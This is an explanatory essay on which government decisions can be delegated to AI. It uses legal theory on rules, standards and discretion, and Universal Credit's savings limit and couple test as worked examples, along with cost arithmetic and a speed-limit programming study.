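# Which decisions can safely be delegated to AI: rules, standards and discretion as a way of sorting them

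## Rules, standards and discretion

Legal theorists divide the norms that officials apply into rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, because the legislature fixed its content in advance and a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because the court works out what speed was reasonable when it decides the case. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among outcomes that the law leaves open. Since at least 2008, legal scholars have used these terms to ask which official decisions a machine may make. A common first answer is to let machines apply rules and leave standards to people. How far that answer holds depends on what makes a norm a rule and what an official does when applying one, and legal philosophers disagree about both.

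### Two questions in a benefit office

Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes in Great Britain. The office handling a claim must decide, among other things, how much the claimant has in savings and whether the claimant lives with someone as a couple. The two questions are connected because the office adds a partner's savings to the claimant's own.

On savings the arithmetic is public. Under the government's guidance, *Universal Credit*, savings below £6,000 do not affect the award, and a claimant with more than £16,000 usually gets nothing. A charity's guide, Turn2us' *Universal Credit (UC)*, gave the same two figures in June 2026. Between them the office deducts £4.35 a month for every £250, or part of £250, above the lower figure. For savings of S pounds in that band the monthly deduction is

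£4.35 × (S − 6,000) / 250, with the fraction rounded up to a whole number.

A claimant with £14,500 is £8,500 over the £6,000 threshold, which is 34 steps and a deduction of £147.90. At exactly £16,000 the deduction reaches £174. One penny more ends the entitlement, as the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, pointed out in *Government efforts to encourage families to save are being undermined*.

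No such calculation can determine whether two people are a couple. Legislation does not define "living together as a married couple", so officials use *Chapter E4* of the Department for Work and Pensions' guidance to judge whether the whole relationship is comparable to a marriage. They consider money, household chores, children, plans for the future and how the two people present themselves to neighbours. No single factor is decisive, and *Chapter E4* warns: "There is more to the determination than the cold, observable facts." In one of its worked examples, Louise moves into the specially adapted home of Andy, a wheelchair user she has known since childhood, and becomes his carer for £100 a week. They keep their money separate and do not socialise together, and Louise takes three weeks off each year to visit her mother. The official decides that they share a household but are not living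 together as a married couple.

Suppose that a few years later Louise and Andy pool their money and go on holiday together. Both facts are relevant under the guidance, but neither has a fixed weight, so an official would have to judge the case again. The charity CPAG similarly advises people who have separated from a partner but still share the home that no factor is conclusive and that the official should look at the situation as a whole.

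### Content before or after people act

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, and an adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards. Kaplow's main concern was cost, since rules typically cost more to write and standards more to apply. The timing also affects how well people can predict a decision. Under a rule, a saver with £15,900 can work out in advance whether a gift of £200 will end the award, whereas Louise, who faces a standard, can at best make a good guess before she moves in with Andy.

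Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how simple the law is. The rules on what counts towards the savings limit are complicated, but officials wrote nearly all of them down before the claimant applied. Wages count as savings if the claimant has not spent them by the end of the monthly assessment period after the one in which they arrived. The proceeds of a house sale do not count for six months, and money from any of seventeen special compensation schemes is exempt without a time limit. Under the department's internal guidance, *Treatment of capital*, a Tax-Free Childcare account counts at 80 per cent of its balance, because the claimant cannot withdraw the government's top-up while on Universal Credit.

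A standard can be very short. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) compared three ways of deciding when airline pilots must stop flying. The first, which was the actual American rule, grounds every pilot at sixty. The second grounds anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third and most elaborate uses tables of age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and disqualifies pilots with certain combinations. By Kaplow's test, the age limit and the tables are both rules, and the short sentence about risk is a standard.

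| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | No commercial flying after the sixtieth birthday | Tables of age, hours, blood pressure and eyesight; the list of what counts as savings |
| **Standard** | No commercial flying for anyone who poses an unreasonable risk | Living together as a married couple, judged on the whole relationship |

For automation, whether the content has been supplied in advance (the rows) matters more than how complex it is (the columns). Complexity burdens a clerk far more than it burdens software, which can search a table of ten thousand combinations about as easily as it can compare two dates. But software cannot look up content that no one has yet supplied.

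The wording of a norm does not always show which row it belongs in. Diver imagined that everyone in aviation had come to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", which would make the vague sentence as clear as the one that names a birthday. Diver suggested that clarity could be tested by experiment, though only expensively and indirectly. A sample of the people who must use the norm would decide a set of hypothetical cases. The experiment would measure what Diver called transparency (how often they agree with one another), congruence (how often they reach the answer the rulemaker wanted) and accessibility (how long they take). Past decisions and official guidance can make a standard more definite in the way Diver imagined, and the couple test already has some fixed limits. Officials may not find that two brothers are living together as a married couple, or that a third person forms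 a couple with either member of a married pair. Rule and standard are therefore the ends of a scale, and a single norm can sit at different points on it for different claimants.

### When a rule misses its purpose

A rule whose content is fixed in advance will fit some cases badly. It is overinclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive when it misses cases within it. Suppose the savings limit exists to reserve support for people who cannot live on their own means. The limit is overinclusive because it can exclude people who need support. Money in a Lifetime ISA, a British account for long-term saving, counts towards the limit even though the holder pays a penalty to withdraw it. The office also ignores debt, so a claimant who has £17,000 and owes £30,000 gets nothing. The limit is also underinclusive because it doesn't count the claimant's own home or personal possessions.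 The owner of a large house and a valuable collection of paintings can pass the savings test with £5,000 in the bank.

A rule can become a worse fit even if its wording doesn't change. In *Saving penalties* (2025), the Resolution Foundation calculated that the two thresholds, which governments have frozen since 2006, would have passed £10,000 and £27,000 if they had risen with inflation. Meanwhile, the share of working-age families with savings above £16,000 grew from 23 per cent in 2006–08 to 32 per cent in 2020–22. Even an office that applied the thresholds without error throughout would have turned people away at ever lower levels of real wealth.

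Every rule generalises, so every rule will probably give the wrong result in some cases. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, counted a generalisation as a rule only so far as officials treat it as a reason for decision even in those cases, where following it defeats its purpose. An official who sets it aside whenever it conflicts with its purpose has only a rule of thumb, and decides, in Schauer's term, particularistically. For example, a police officer ordered to ticket all drivers above 55 miles per hour, and no others, measures speeds but has no say over which speed is too fast or who deserves to be excused. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" decides both. Schauer allowed for positions in between, such as the official who decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule among those merits.

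A text therefore becomes a rule through the way people treat it. The £16,000 limit is a rule in an office whose staff refuse the Lifetime ISA holder with regret, but a rule of thumb in one whose staff would approve the same claimant. Software applies the limit strictly, whatever the staff did before, so automation can turn a guideline that officials used to bend into a rule without any change to its wording. If the legislature wanted a rule in Schauer's sense, though, a machine that cannot make exceptions applies it as intended.

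Extending a rule beyond its wording also takes more authority than making an exception to it. Schauer observed that letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "no dogs" sign seems a modest step, while stretching the sign to keep out bears and pigs claims more power for whoever enforces it. Schauer added that this impression rests on a view about which official errors are worse. Most people would probably share that view in the benefit office, and think it worse to deny the home-owner with £5,000 money that the law grants than to bend the law by overlooking a few hundred pounds in a Lifetime ISA.

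### The settled core and the uncertain edge

All this assumes that the official can tell whether the rule's words cover the case, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought was often impossible. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers a motor car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, in which somebody must take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies. Logic alone cannot settle these cases, because it yields a conclusion only after someone has classified the facts.

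In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty open texture and argued that good drafting can reduce it but never remove it, because rules for interpreting words consist of words that need interpreting too. Lawmakers also cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the combinations they failed to foresee. Whoever banned vehicles chose quiet over cars, but nobody has chosen between quiet and a child's electric toy car until a child brings one to the gate. If the world had a finite number of features and lawmakers knew all of them, they could provide for everything beforehand, and this, Hart wrote, "would be a world fit for 'mechanical' jurisprudence".

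The amount of the savings limit is clear enough, but it can be hard to tell what counts as "savings". Cryptoassets, for example, did not exist in 2006. The government's guidance now lists them as savings, but someone had to decide to include them. A program using an older list would have left them out, and nothing in its output would have shown that the question was open.

Hart's description of the worst kind of judge closely fits the work of programmers. Applying a ban on vehicles in a park, such a judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out some of its features (it normally runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself) and treats them as necessary and sufficient in every case. The judge therefore bans the electric toy car but not the bicycle or the aeroplane, whatever the park is for. Hart doubted that many real judges had decided so blindly, but a programmer who must define "vehicle"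 for a computer has to do something similar deliberately. On Hart's account, mechanical decision is sound in a rule's core cases. In borderline cases, it either repeats a choice that someone made before seeing the case or makes one that nobody authorised.

Standards also have a core of settled cases. Hart noted that some prices are so high that no one could think them fair. Similarly, it is easy to decide that two unmarried people live as a couple if they have a child together, share all their money and tell the department in writing that they do, even though this standard is as open as any in the benefit system. Sorting decisions only by the type of norm will therefore send some easy cases to people and some difficult ones to machines.

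The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked the idea of a core on different grounds, objecting that Hart had reduced interpretation to finding the meaning of individual words. Suppose that local people want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think the ban was meant for it. If Fuller is right, nobody can recognise a core case without asking what the rule is for. On Schauer's account, the truck is another instance of overinclusion, and officials who are serious about having a rule keep the truck out. In either case, a program that looked for unclear wording would find none and would treat the truck as a routine case.

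### Discretion, weak and strong

Hart concluded that an official has discretion when it is unclear whether a rule applies. The choice should be reasonable, but the law does not dictate it. Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher, objected in "The Model of Rules" (1967) that "discretion" has several meanings that should be kept apart. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because carrying out the order takes judgement. If the order is to pick any five men, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because the lieutenant has set no standard for the choice. In a second weak sense, an official has discretion when no one else may reverse the decision.

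Dworkin argued that Hart had moved, without an argument, from the obvious claim that judges have weak discretion to the claim that they have strong discretion. Dworkin held that principles still bind the judge when no rule settles a case. Principles have weight, whereas rules either apply or don't. The best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which a New York court refused to let a grandson inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, even though the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the estate. The court relied on the principle that no one should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin concluded that a hard case can have a right answer that the judge has a duty to find.

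The argument continued after this objection. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both Dworkin's conclusion and the division into rules and principles behind it, and Shiner later reexamined Hart's chapter to see whether it commits Hart to strong discretion after all. Some of the text suggests it does. Where an authority has to set a "fair rate" for an industry, Hart denied that there is a uniquely correct answer and asked only for a reasonable compromise between interests.

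Neither philosopher offers much support for mechanical decisions outside the plain cases. Dworkin believed in right answers but thought that judges reach them by weighing principles, which a table cannot do. Still, the difference between weak and strong discretion matters to an office that wants to delegate. If the couple question calls for weak discretion, a machine's answer can be right or wrong, and the office can test it against careful human decisions. Under strong discretion, there is no right answer to test against. An official who may choose any twenty files for a spot check cannot choose the wrong ones, so a random number generator would do just as well. When the choice matters more, as with a hardship fund that has no criteria, an office that delegates it is delegating policymaking and cannot use an error rate to judge the results.

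*Riggs* is hard to reconcile with any strict view of rules, because the court departed from the clear words of the statute. Schauer accommodated such cases by describing the rules of existing legal systems as presumptive, meaning that officials ordinarily follow them but do not treat them as conclusive. If he is right, even the clearest rule needs a way to refer a case to a person when applying the rule would produce a monstrous result. Software that cannot do this applies the law more strictly than the courts do.

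### Kinds of machine and degrees of handing over

One type of system that makes or prepares official decisions is a rule engine, software that executes conditions people have written out. The Law Commission of England and Wales is referring to this type when it describes algorithms as "a set of rules or instructions to be followed", a passage quoted in Whittaker's *Automated decision-making by public bodies*. Given a verified balance, a rule engine compares it with £16,000 and calculates the deduction. The same facts always produce the same result, and an auditor can trace every step. A rule engine can't decide whether two people are a couple until someone turns that test into conditions, such as three points for a joint bank account and five for a child, and doing so replaces the standard with a rule.

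Developers build a statistical predictor by fitting a model to thousands of old files. The model then gives each new file a score, such as the probability that officials would judge two people to be a couple. Comparing a bank balance with a fixed limit doesn't require a predictor. On the couple question, the score reflects what officials have tended to decide, including their mistakes. Hart thought that an official deciding a case at the edge of a rule extends a line of earlier cases, and must be able to defend the resemblance as legally relevant. A predictor also extends a line of cases, but it relies on whatever features went with past outcomes, so it treats a shared surname and a shared postcode alike if they predict equally well.

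A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It can read a whole case file along with the guidance and write a reasoned decision. Of these systems, only a language model can apply a phrase like "comparable to a marriage" without someone first converting it into points or scores. This removes the old technical reason for not letting machines apply standards, but it doesn't show how good the decisions are or whether the written reasons are what produced them. Language models can also help apply plain rules, for example by extracting the balance from a bank statement so that a rule engine can check it. Combining the two this way saves time but adds a risk of misreading that the rule engine alone did not have.

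Offices also differ in how much they let a system's output determine a decision. The official term "automated decision-making" is too broad to help much here, so it is more useful to ask when a person decides. In the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the term means using digital technology to assist a decision, which would include using a spreadsheet. The survey of public law in Mondaq (2025) uses it for decisions with "varying degrees of human input and oversight".

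When the system only advises, it drafts or recommends, and an official decides every case before anything happens to the claimant. Strictly, a decision is delegated only when the system's output takes effect without a person having decided the case first, but an official who signs every draft unread has delegated in practice. Under review on request, the letter goes out and an official looks at the file only if the claimant complains. The claimant therefore has to spot any mistakes, and can redo the savings sum but has no comparable way to check a finding about a relationship. When the system's decision is final, no person reviews it. How far the law allows each arrangement is a separate question.

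Hart illustrated finality with a game whose players keep the score themselves until they appoint a scorer. From then on "the score is what the scorer says it is", in the sense that no player can overrule the scorer. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer can still get it wrong. Hart gave the name "scorer's discretion" to a different game, in which there is nothing to get wrong. If an office gives a machine the final word on the savings limit, the legal limit is still £16,000 and the machine can still make mistakes, but nobody is left to correct them. Finality is riskier for the question of who is living as a couple, because that norm takes much of its content from the decisions themselves. After some years of unreviewed output, officials would have little else to consult about what living as a couple means, and the office would be playing scorer's discretion without having chosen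 to.

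## Sorting decisions by the norm that governs them

Under the proposal to automate rules and leave standards to people, a program would apply the benefit office's savings limit and an official would decide the couple question. The proposal is appealing partly because the office can sort its decisions by reading its own legislation, before it buys or tests anything.

### Citron's test

Citron (2008), a law professor, worked out the proposal in detail in *Technological Due Process*. Computers had once helped American officials apply rules, but by then they were making many decisions themselves. Automated systems ended people's food stamps and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), picked out parents who supposedly owed child support, and ruled small businesses ineligible for federal contracts. Citron wanted agencies to have a better reason for automating a decision than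 saving money.

Citron credited rules with making the consequences of an action predictable, so that people can plan, and with making officials treat like cases alike. Rules also stop officials from favouring likeable claimants and spare them from rethinking questions that come up every day. Standards, by contrast, let officials fit the outcome to the facts and take account of technology that nobody foresaw. They also press officials to explain how they weighed competing considerations, whereas the drafters of a rule have usually done that weighing out of sight.

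The test starts from Citron's premise that software "predetermines an outcome for a set of facts". An agency that automates a policy has therefore chosen to govern by rules, whatever form the policy took before. Citron concluded that automation is better where consistency matters more than discretion, and where officials' prejudice is a greater danger than automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a computer gave it. Automation also suits questions that need no judgement about the particular situation, but agencies should not automate decisions that call for a standard.

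Citron identified those decisions from the legal text. A provision that an official "may" do something explicitly gives the official discretion. Indeterminate words do so implicitly when they make the official balance conflicting considerations that have no exact weights. Citron would also keep people in charge wherever a claimant can plead extenuating circumstances, because programmers can't write responses to excuses they haven't anticipated. On this test, the office can automate the savings limit, but not the couple question or a hardship fund from which officials "may" make payments.

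When officials stay in charge, their prejudices can continue to affect decisions. Citron accepted that mistakes in code would probably help some people and hurt others, while a prejudiced official would go on harming the same group. She proposed software that leaves the decision to the official but lists the factors to consider and requires the official to enter reasons and the weight given to each factor. Her concession, however, concerned code that people write by hand. A statistical predictor trained on a prejudiced official's files would probably reproduce the prejudice across far more cases.

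Citron warned that the savings from automation could lead agencies to choose rules over standards for "cost and convenience", even where rules give worse results. Florida cut the workforce of the department responsible by 43 per cent after automating public benefits, and Texas expected to do without 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years. In Massachusetts, according to a legal-services worker whom Citron cited, technology specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Programmers may also distort a rule as they encode it, as they did in Colorado's benefits system.

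Citron wrote that agencies should not automate standards and cannot automate policies that require discretion. Language models have made such automation possible, so the argument against it now has to rest on other grounds, such as how good a model's answers are and who takes responsibility for the content those answers give to the law. The calculations behind the warning about cost have also changed.

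### When a rule pays for itself

Because rules typically cost more to write and standards more to apply, Kaplow treated the choice of form largely as a question of how often people will use the law. Let W be the cost of writing a norm and A the cost of applying it to one case. Over n cases a rule costs W(rule) + n × A(rule), and a standard costs W(standard) + n × A(standard). The rule is cheaper when

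n > [W(rule) − W(standard)] / [A(standard) − A(rule)].

There have to be enough cases for the total saving from applying the rule to exceed the extra cost of writing it.

Suppose that a detailed rule on who counts as a couple would cost £450,000 more to write than the present standard, including drafting, consultation and legislation. Investigating and judging a relationship under the standard takes £300 of an official's time, and applying the rule would take £30. The rule would save £270 a case, so it would recover its extra cost after about 1,667 cases (£450,000 / £270). An office with 20,000 cases a year would reach that number in a month.

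If a language model can apply the standard for £5 a case and the rule for £1, the saving from using the rule falls to £4 a case. For the same office, this reduces the annual saving in running costs from £5.4 million to £80,000. The break-even point rises to 112,500 cases, which would take the office more than five and a half years to decide. If Parliament replaced the rule after three years, the office would have saved £240,000 on an outlay of £450,000.

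AI could also make rules cheaper to write. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) predicted that lawmakers would enact general goals and machines would translate them into specific instructions, or "micro-directives", with the benefits of both rules and standards but the drawbacks of neither. The extra cost of writing the rule would have to fall from £450,000 to about £6,700 for the break-even to return to 1,667 cases at a saving of £4 per case. Drafting might become that cheap, but consulting the public and getting a majority to agree on which relationships count probably won't, because much of that cost is the time people spend disagreeing.

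So the argument that rules are cheaper to run is much weaker than it was in 2008, and the temptation Citron described can now work in reverse. An agency can leave a norm vague, save the £450,000, and let a model decide what the norm means in each case. Nobody would then have debated what "living as a couple" means, in a legislature or anywhere else. A standard that officials apply has the same defect to a degree, but officials can at least answer for the meaning they have given it.

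The sum also leaves out mistakes. The cost of applying each norm should include the expected harm from wrong decisions, which is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the average harm it does. Wrong decisions here include misreadings and correct applications of a rule that defeat its purpose. Suppose a wrong decision about a couple does £2,000 of harm, and the detailed rule produces one more wrong result per hundred cases than the standard because it fits some relationships badly. That adds £20 a case to the cost of the rule. When officials did the work, this would have cut the saving only from £270 to £250 a case and moved the break-even to 1,800 cases. With the model, it turns a saving of £4 into a loss of £16, so the rule doesn't pay for itself however many cases there are.

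The same arithmetic can favour the rule. If the model makes one more mistake per hundred cases under the standard than under the rule, the rule's advantage grows from £4 to £24 a case and the break-even falls to 18,750 cases, less than a year's work. Once applying the law costs almost nothing, a one-percentage-point difference in error rates matters more than the whole difference in running costs. An office can easily look up the price of running a model, but it has to test the model on real files to learn the error rates.

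The number of decided cases is also a poor measure of how many people use a law. Kaplow counted the cost to people who have to work out what the law requires before they act, many of whom never have a case decided. Suppose that 50,000 people a year wonder whether moving in with someone will end their award, and that a vague standard costs each of them £9 more in advice and lost time than a clear rule would. The extra £450,000 would pay for the rule within a year, even if the rule saved the office nothing.

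Computation may reduce this disadvantage too. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction make standards less uncertain, which is their main weakness compared with fixed rules. If Louise could run her plans through the same model the office uses, she would get a fairly good forecast before moving in with Andy. But the forecast holds only while the office keeps that model and its instructions unchanged. A published rule is a firmer basis for her plans because it stays in force until someone openly amends it.

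### Stakes, reversibility, frequency and visibility

Knowing whether a rule, a standard or discretion governs a decision gives some idea of how likely a mistake is, but almost none of how much harm the mistake would do. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegating it. The paper is about AI agents that pass work to one another and to people, so not all of the list suits a public office. The characteristic closest to the distinction between rules and standards is subjectivity, meaning how far success is a matter of preference rather than fact. Others include how severe the consequences of failure are, whether the task's effects are reversible, and how much effort it takes to check the result.

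Tomašev and colleagues illustrated reversibility by contrasting drafting an email, which the sender can still delete, with sending it. Many official decisions allow a similar pause. An office can tell a claimant that payments will stop in a month, and easily correct a mistake if the claimant replies in that time. If the office stops the payments first and invites a complaint afterwards, it can only partly undo the same decision, because back-payment doesn't restore a tenancy the claimant has lost.

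In Kaplow's calculation, frequent decisions are better candidates for automation, but frequency also multiplies mistakes. An official who misreads a file harms one claimant, whereas a fault in a program affects every case with the same features until somebody notices. The number of people harmed is roughly the number of decisions a year multiplied by the share affected and by the years before discovery. In an office with 20,000 cases a year, a fault that affects 2 per cent of them harms about 33 people if someone finds it after a month and 1,200 if someone finds it after three years.

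How soon someone finds a mistake depends on who can see it. People who get less than they expected may complain, but people who get too much rarely do, and those who never learn of a decision can't. Even a claimant who suspects a fault may be unable to prove it. Citron pointed out that expert evidence about a program's logic costs too much for one claimant's hearing, even though correcting the fault might prevent errors in thousands of other cases.

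The table compares four decisions on these factors. The first comes from Citron, who reported that election offices were removing voters from the rolls without notice.

| Decision | Norm | Stakes | Can the office undo it? | Frequency | Who would notice a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a voter whom records show as dead | Rule | The right to vote | Not after polling day | Thousands at once, when the office matches records | Perhaps nobody until the voter tries to vote |
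| Fining a driver for overstaying a paid hour | Rule | A modest sum | Yes, with a refund | Many every day | The driver, who has the ticket |
| Finding that two claimants live as a couple | Standard | Monthly income | Only partly | Often | The claimants, who can disagree but cannot redo the calculation |
| Waiving a £2 library fine for "good reason" | Standard | £2 | Yes | Now and then | The borrower, if the library refuses |

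An office that sorted decisions by the norm alone would automate those about the voter and the driver, and keep staff for the couple and the library fine. It would do better to keep staff for the voter and automate the library fine. The rule that removes dead people from the electoral register is very clear, and software will apply it perfectly to the records it has. But the records may confuse two people who share a name and a date of birth, and if no letter goes out, the living one will learn of the removal only at the polling station. Software could still compile the list, provided that the office writes to each person and a member of staff confirms each removal. The library could already let a model decide what counts as a good reason for waiving a fine, because even if the model waived far too many, the library would lose only a few pounds a week.

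Canada's government scores several of these factors. Federal departments that plan to automate a decision must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which asks 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The questions on impact, which cover people's rights, health and economic interests and how reversible and lasting the decision is, are worth up to 52 points, while the single question about the type of decision is worth up to 8. A department's percentage score puts the system on one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, including more human involvement. In earlier wording, the Secretariat described decisions with the least impact as "reversible and brief" and those with the most as "irreversible and perpetual". The guidance also suggests more frequent reviews where volumes are high.

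The weighting seems about right, but because the tool adds up points, a low score for data or project risks can offset part of a high score for grave and permanent harm, even though good data doesn't make losing a vote any less serious. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero elsewhere would reach 31 per cent, which is only Level II, "moderate impact", though no real project would score zero on everything else. Under the tool's instructions, departments that don't know an answer also choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that has never checked whether it can reverse a decision looks safer than one that has found that it can't. It would be safer to rule out delegation wherever the harm would be serious and irreversible, whatever the other scores.

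### Whether discretion is a bar

Some later scholars argue that a decision can be delegated to a machine even if it involves discretion. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagined a local health authority that inspects fruit vendors. It cannot visit them all every day, so an official chooses which to inspect, perhaps because of past trouble with a vendor, on a hunch, or after happening to walk past the shop. Covilla argued that a machine-learning system can make this choice without a person, because the choice rests on correlations, which such systems are good at finding. If an inspector finds rotten fruit, the authority may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the finding. Covilla would leave that decision to an official, because a sanction can harm the owner's rights.

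The example exposes a weakness in Citron's reading of "may". A statute under which the authority "may inspect" any vendor gives as much discretion as one under which it "may close" the shop, so on her test both decisions stay with people. But no vendor has a right to be left out of today's inspections. Legislatures sometimes use "may" because the decision needs wisdom, and sometimes because it doesn't much matter which option the official picks.

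Covilla argued that full automation is unsuitable where the result could harm the rights of the person concerned or undermine important public policy goals. It suits technical assessments but not policy choices, and people should decide any appeal. In public procurement, for example, an algorithm could use earlier contracts to help officials draft the criteria for awarding a new one, but officials should decide what to buy and how much to spend.

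However, the choice of whom to inspect also affects who gets punished. Suppose two vendors are equally careful and each has rotten fruit on display on one day in twenty. An inspector who visits the first shop once a year has a 5 per cent chance of finding some, while one who visits the second twelve times, on unrelated days, has a 46 per cent chance of finding some at least once. If the system learns from those findings, it will send inspectors back to the second shop, whose record will look worse each year, while most of the first shop's rotten fruit goes unrecorded. A single choice of shop harms nobody's rights, as Covilla argued, but a few years of such choices can largely determine who gets fined. Choosing which shops to inspect is therefore a frequent, low-stakes decision whose errors are almost invisible. An authority could automate it with fair confidence if it also inspected some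 shops at random, so that it would learn about the vendors the system ignores.

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) went further and expected machines to take over discretionary decisions on which people's livelihoods depend. In one example, a system reads a claimant's medical records and determines whether the probability of disability is high enough to qualify for benefits. He pointed out that much of American administrative law exists to control officials' discretion, so a system that applies the legislature's policy without favouritism or shirking serves the law's aims. Human decisions are also a low standard to beat. A 2011 study found that, in one office that handled disability benefit appeals, the approval rates of the fifteen busiest judges ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent.

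That range is a serious problem for anyone who would keep standards with people on principle. A claimant whose chances depend on which judge decides the case isn't getting the careful attention to individual facts for which Citron valued standards. Replacing fifteen judges with one system would at least treat like claimants alike, but it would apply one view of disability to everyone, and someone has to choose that view. In Coglianese's example, much of that choice lies in where the threshold is set. Raising it from 50 to 70 per cent would turn away every claimant in between. Coglianese thought that having to specify such goals mathematically would be good for democracy, because it would push legislators to be clear. A language model works without such a specification, so an office that uses one gets this benefit only if it writes down its policy anyway.

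Coglianese compared justifying the use of a learning system to justifying the use of a thermometer. An official who penalises a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe its algorithm in general terms and show that the results meet the stated objective at least as well as the existing process does. He worried that even an accurate and accountable system might leave people with nobody to listen to them with empathy, so he wanted agencies to keep offering human contact, which they can do without having a human make the decision.

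The comparison with a thermometer works when there is something independent to measure. Coglianese cited a US veterans' agency that used an algorithm to predict which veterans were at high risk of suicide, because experienced psychiatrists predicted it badly. Later events show how accurate such predictions are, but they don't show whether two people were living as a couple in March. An agency deciding that question can compare the system with past decisions, but if officials are as erratic as those fifteen judges, agreement with them is weak evidence that the system is right. The agency could instead have several careful officials independently decide the same sample of files, much as Diver proposed for testing how clear a norm is. It can then count the system's mistakes in the cases where nearly all the officials agree. If they split evenly, there is no such benchmark, and automating those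 cases means choosing a policy.

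## Finding judgement hidden in rules, and turning standards into rules

Applying the savings limit, the example so far of a decision that software can make, can require judgement. Comparing a total with £16,000 is the easiest part. Someone first has to establish what the claimant owns and what it is worth, which can take as much judgement as deciding whether two people are a couple. An office therefore needs to break a decision into parts before choosing which to automate.

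### Six steps in a savings decision

Most official decisions involve six steps. An official finds the facts, classifies them in legal terms, chooses a reading of the norm if more than one is possible, applies it, checks for exceptions and chooses a remedy. The steps rarely come in strict order, because an official can't tell which facts to look for without some reading of the norm. The table shows the six steps for the savings limit under the Universal Credit Regulations 2013.

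| Step | For the savings limit | How much judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Which accounts, shares and land the claimant has, and what they would sell for | Little for a bank balance, a lot for land or shares in a family firm |
| Classifying them | Whether money in the claimant's name is really the claimant's | A lot when relatives share an account |
| Choosing the reading | Whether a new kind of asset counts | Little until one appears, as cryptoassets did |
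| Applying the norm | Adding up, comparing the total with the thresholds, calculating the deduction | None |
| Checking exceptions | Whether to ignore an asset, or to count money the claimant no longer has | None for dates and lists, a lot for questions of purpose |
| Choosing the remedy | Whether to recover money the office overpaid, and how fast | A lot, because the department "may" recover it |

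Ownership is often the difficult part. Officials treat the owners of a shared asset as having equal shares unless there is evidence otherwise. Suppose a claimant has £9,000 and also shares an account containing £16,000 with an elderly mother. With equal shares, the claimant has £17,000 and gets nothing. But perhaps the mother's pension goes into the account, and the claimant's name is on it only to pay her bills. If the evidence shows that all but £2,000 is hers, the claimant has £11,000 and loses only £87 a month. Software can easily apply the presumption of equal shares, but someone has to weigh the evidence against it.

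Valuation can be just as decisive. An asset such as land counts at its market value, minus 10 per cent if selling it would involve costs, and minus any debt secured on it. A claimant with £10,000 in the bank and a small plot that would sell for £6,500 has £15,850 and qualifies. If the plot would sell for £7,000, the total is £16,300 and the claimant doesn't qualify. Two competent valuers could easily differ by £500 over a field that nobody has tried to sell.

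The exceptions include a standard. Officials count money that a claimant gave away to get the benefit, so if someone with £16,100 gives a £200 birthday present, whether that brings them under the limit depends on why they gave it. Officials don't count money spent on goods and services if the spending was reasonable in the circumstances. They may therefore have to judge whether the amount someone spent on a wedding, for example, was reasonable before they can compare that person's savings with the limit.

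Dividing the work this way lets an office automate some steps and leave others to staff. Citron described how Florida's benefits system left staff to decide whether "hardship" justified paying someone beyond the state's time limit. A worker interviewed the claimant by telephone and typed in the answer, and the software did the rest. In some Medicaid systems, by contrast, no one considered whether a case was exceptional unless the doctor asked for a review. If a doctor billed for twelve services and the state normally covered ten, the software paid for ten.

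Steps that don't look like decisions are easy to overlook. In 2005, Florida's online application made people choose their status from a menu that had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled these relatives to apply, but the form was the only way to do so and staff could not override it, so whoever wrote the menu had in effect refused all of them at the classifying step.

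Mistakes also accumulate across steps. If an office gets each of the six steps right 98 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all six right in only about 89 per cent of cases. An office that tests its software only on the arithmetic would be checking the step least likely to go wrong.

### One speed limit, fifty-two programs

Even a speed limit involves more of these steps than it seems to. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits on one journey. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They all received the same list of speed limits and the same speeds, taken from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. They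 had two weeks to write programs that would detect violations and issue mock tickets.

The programmers worked separately. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, their results for that hour-long drive ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

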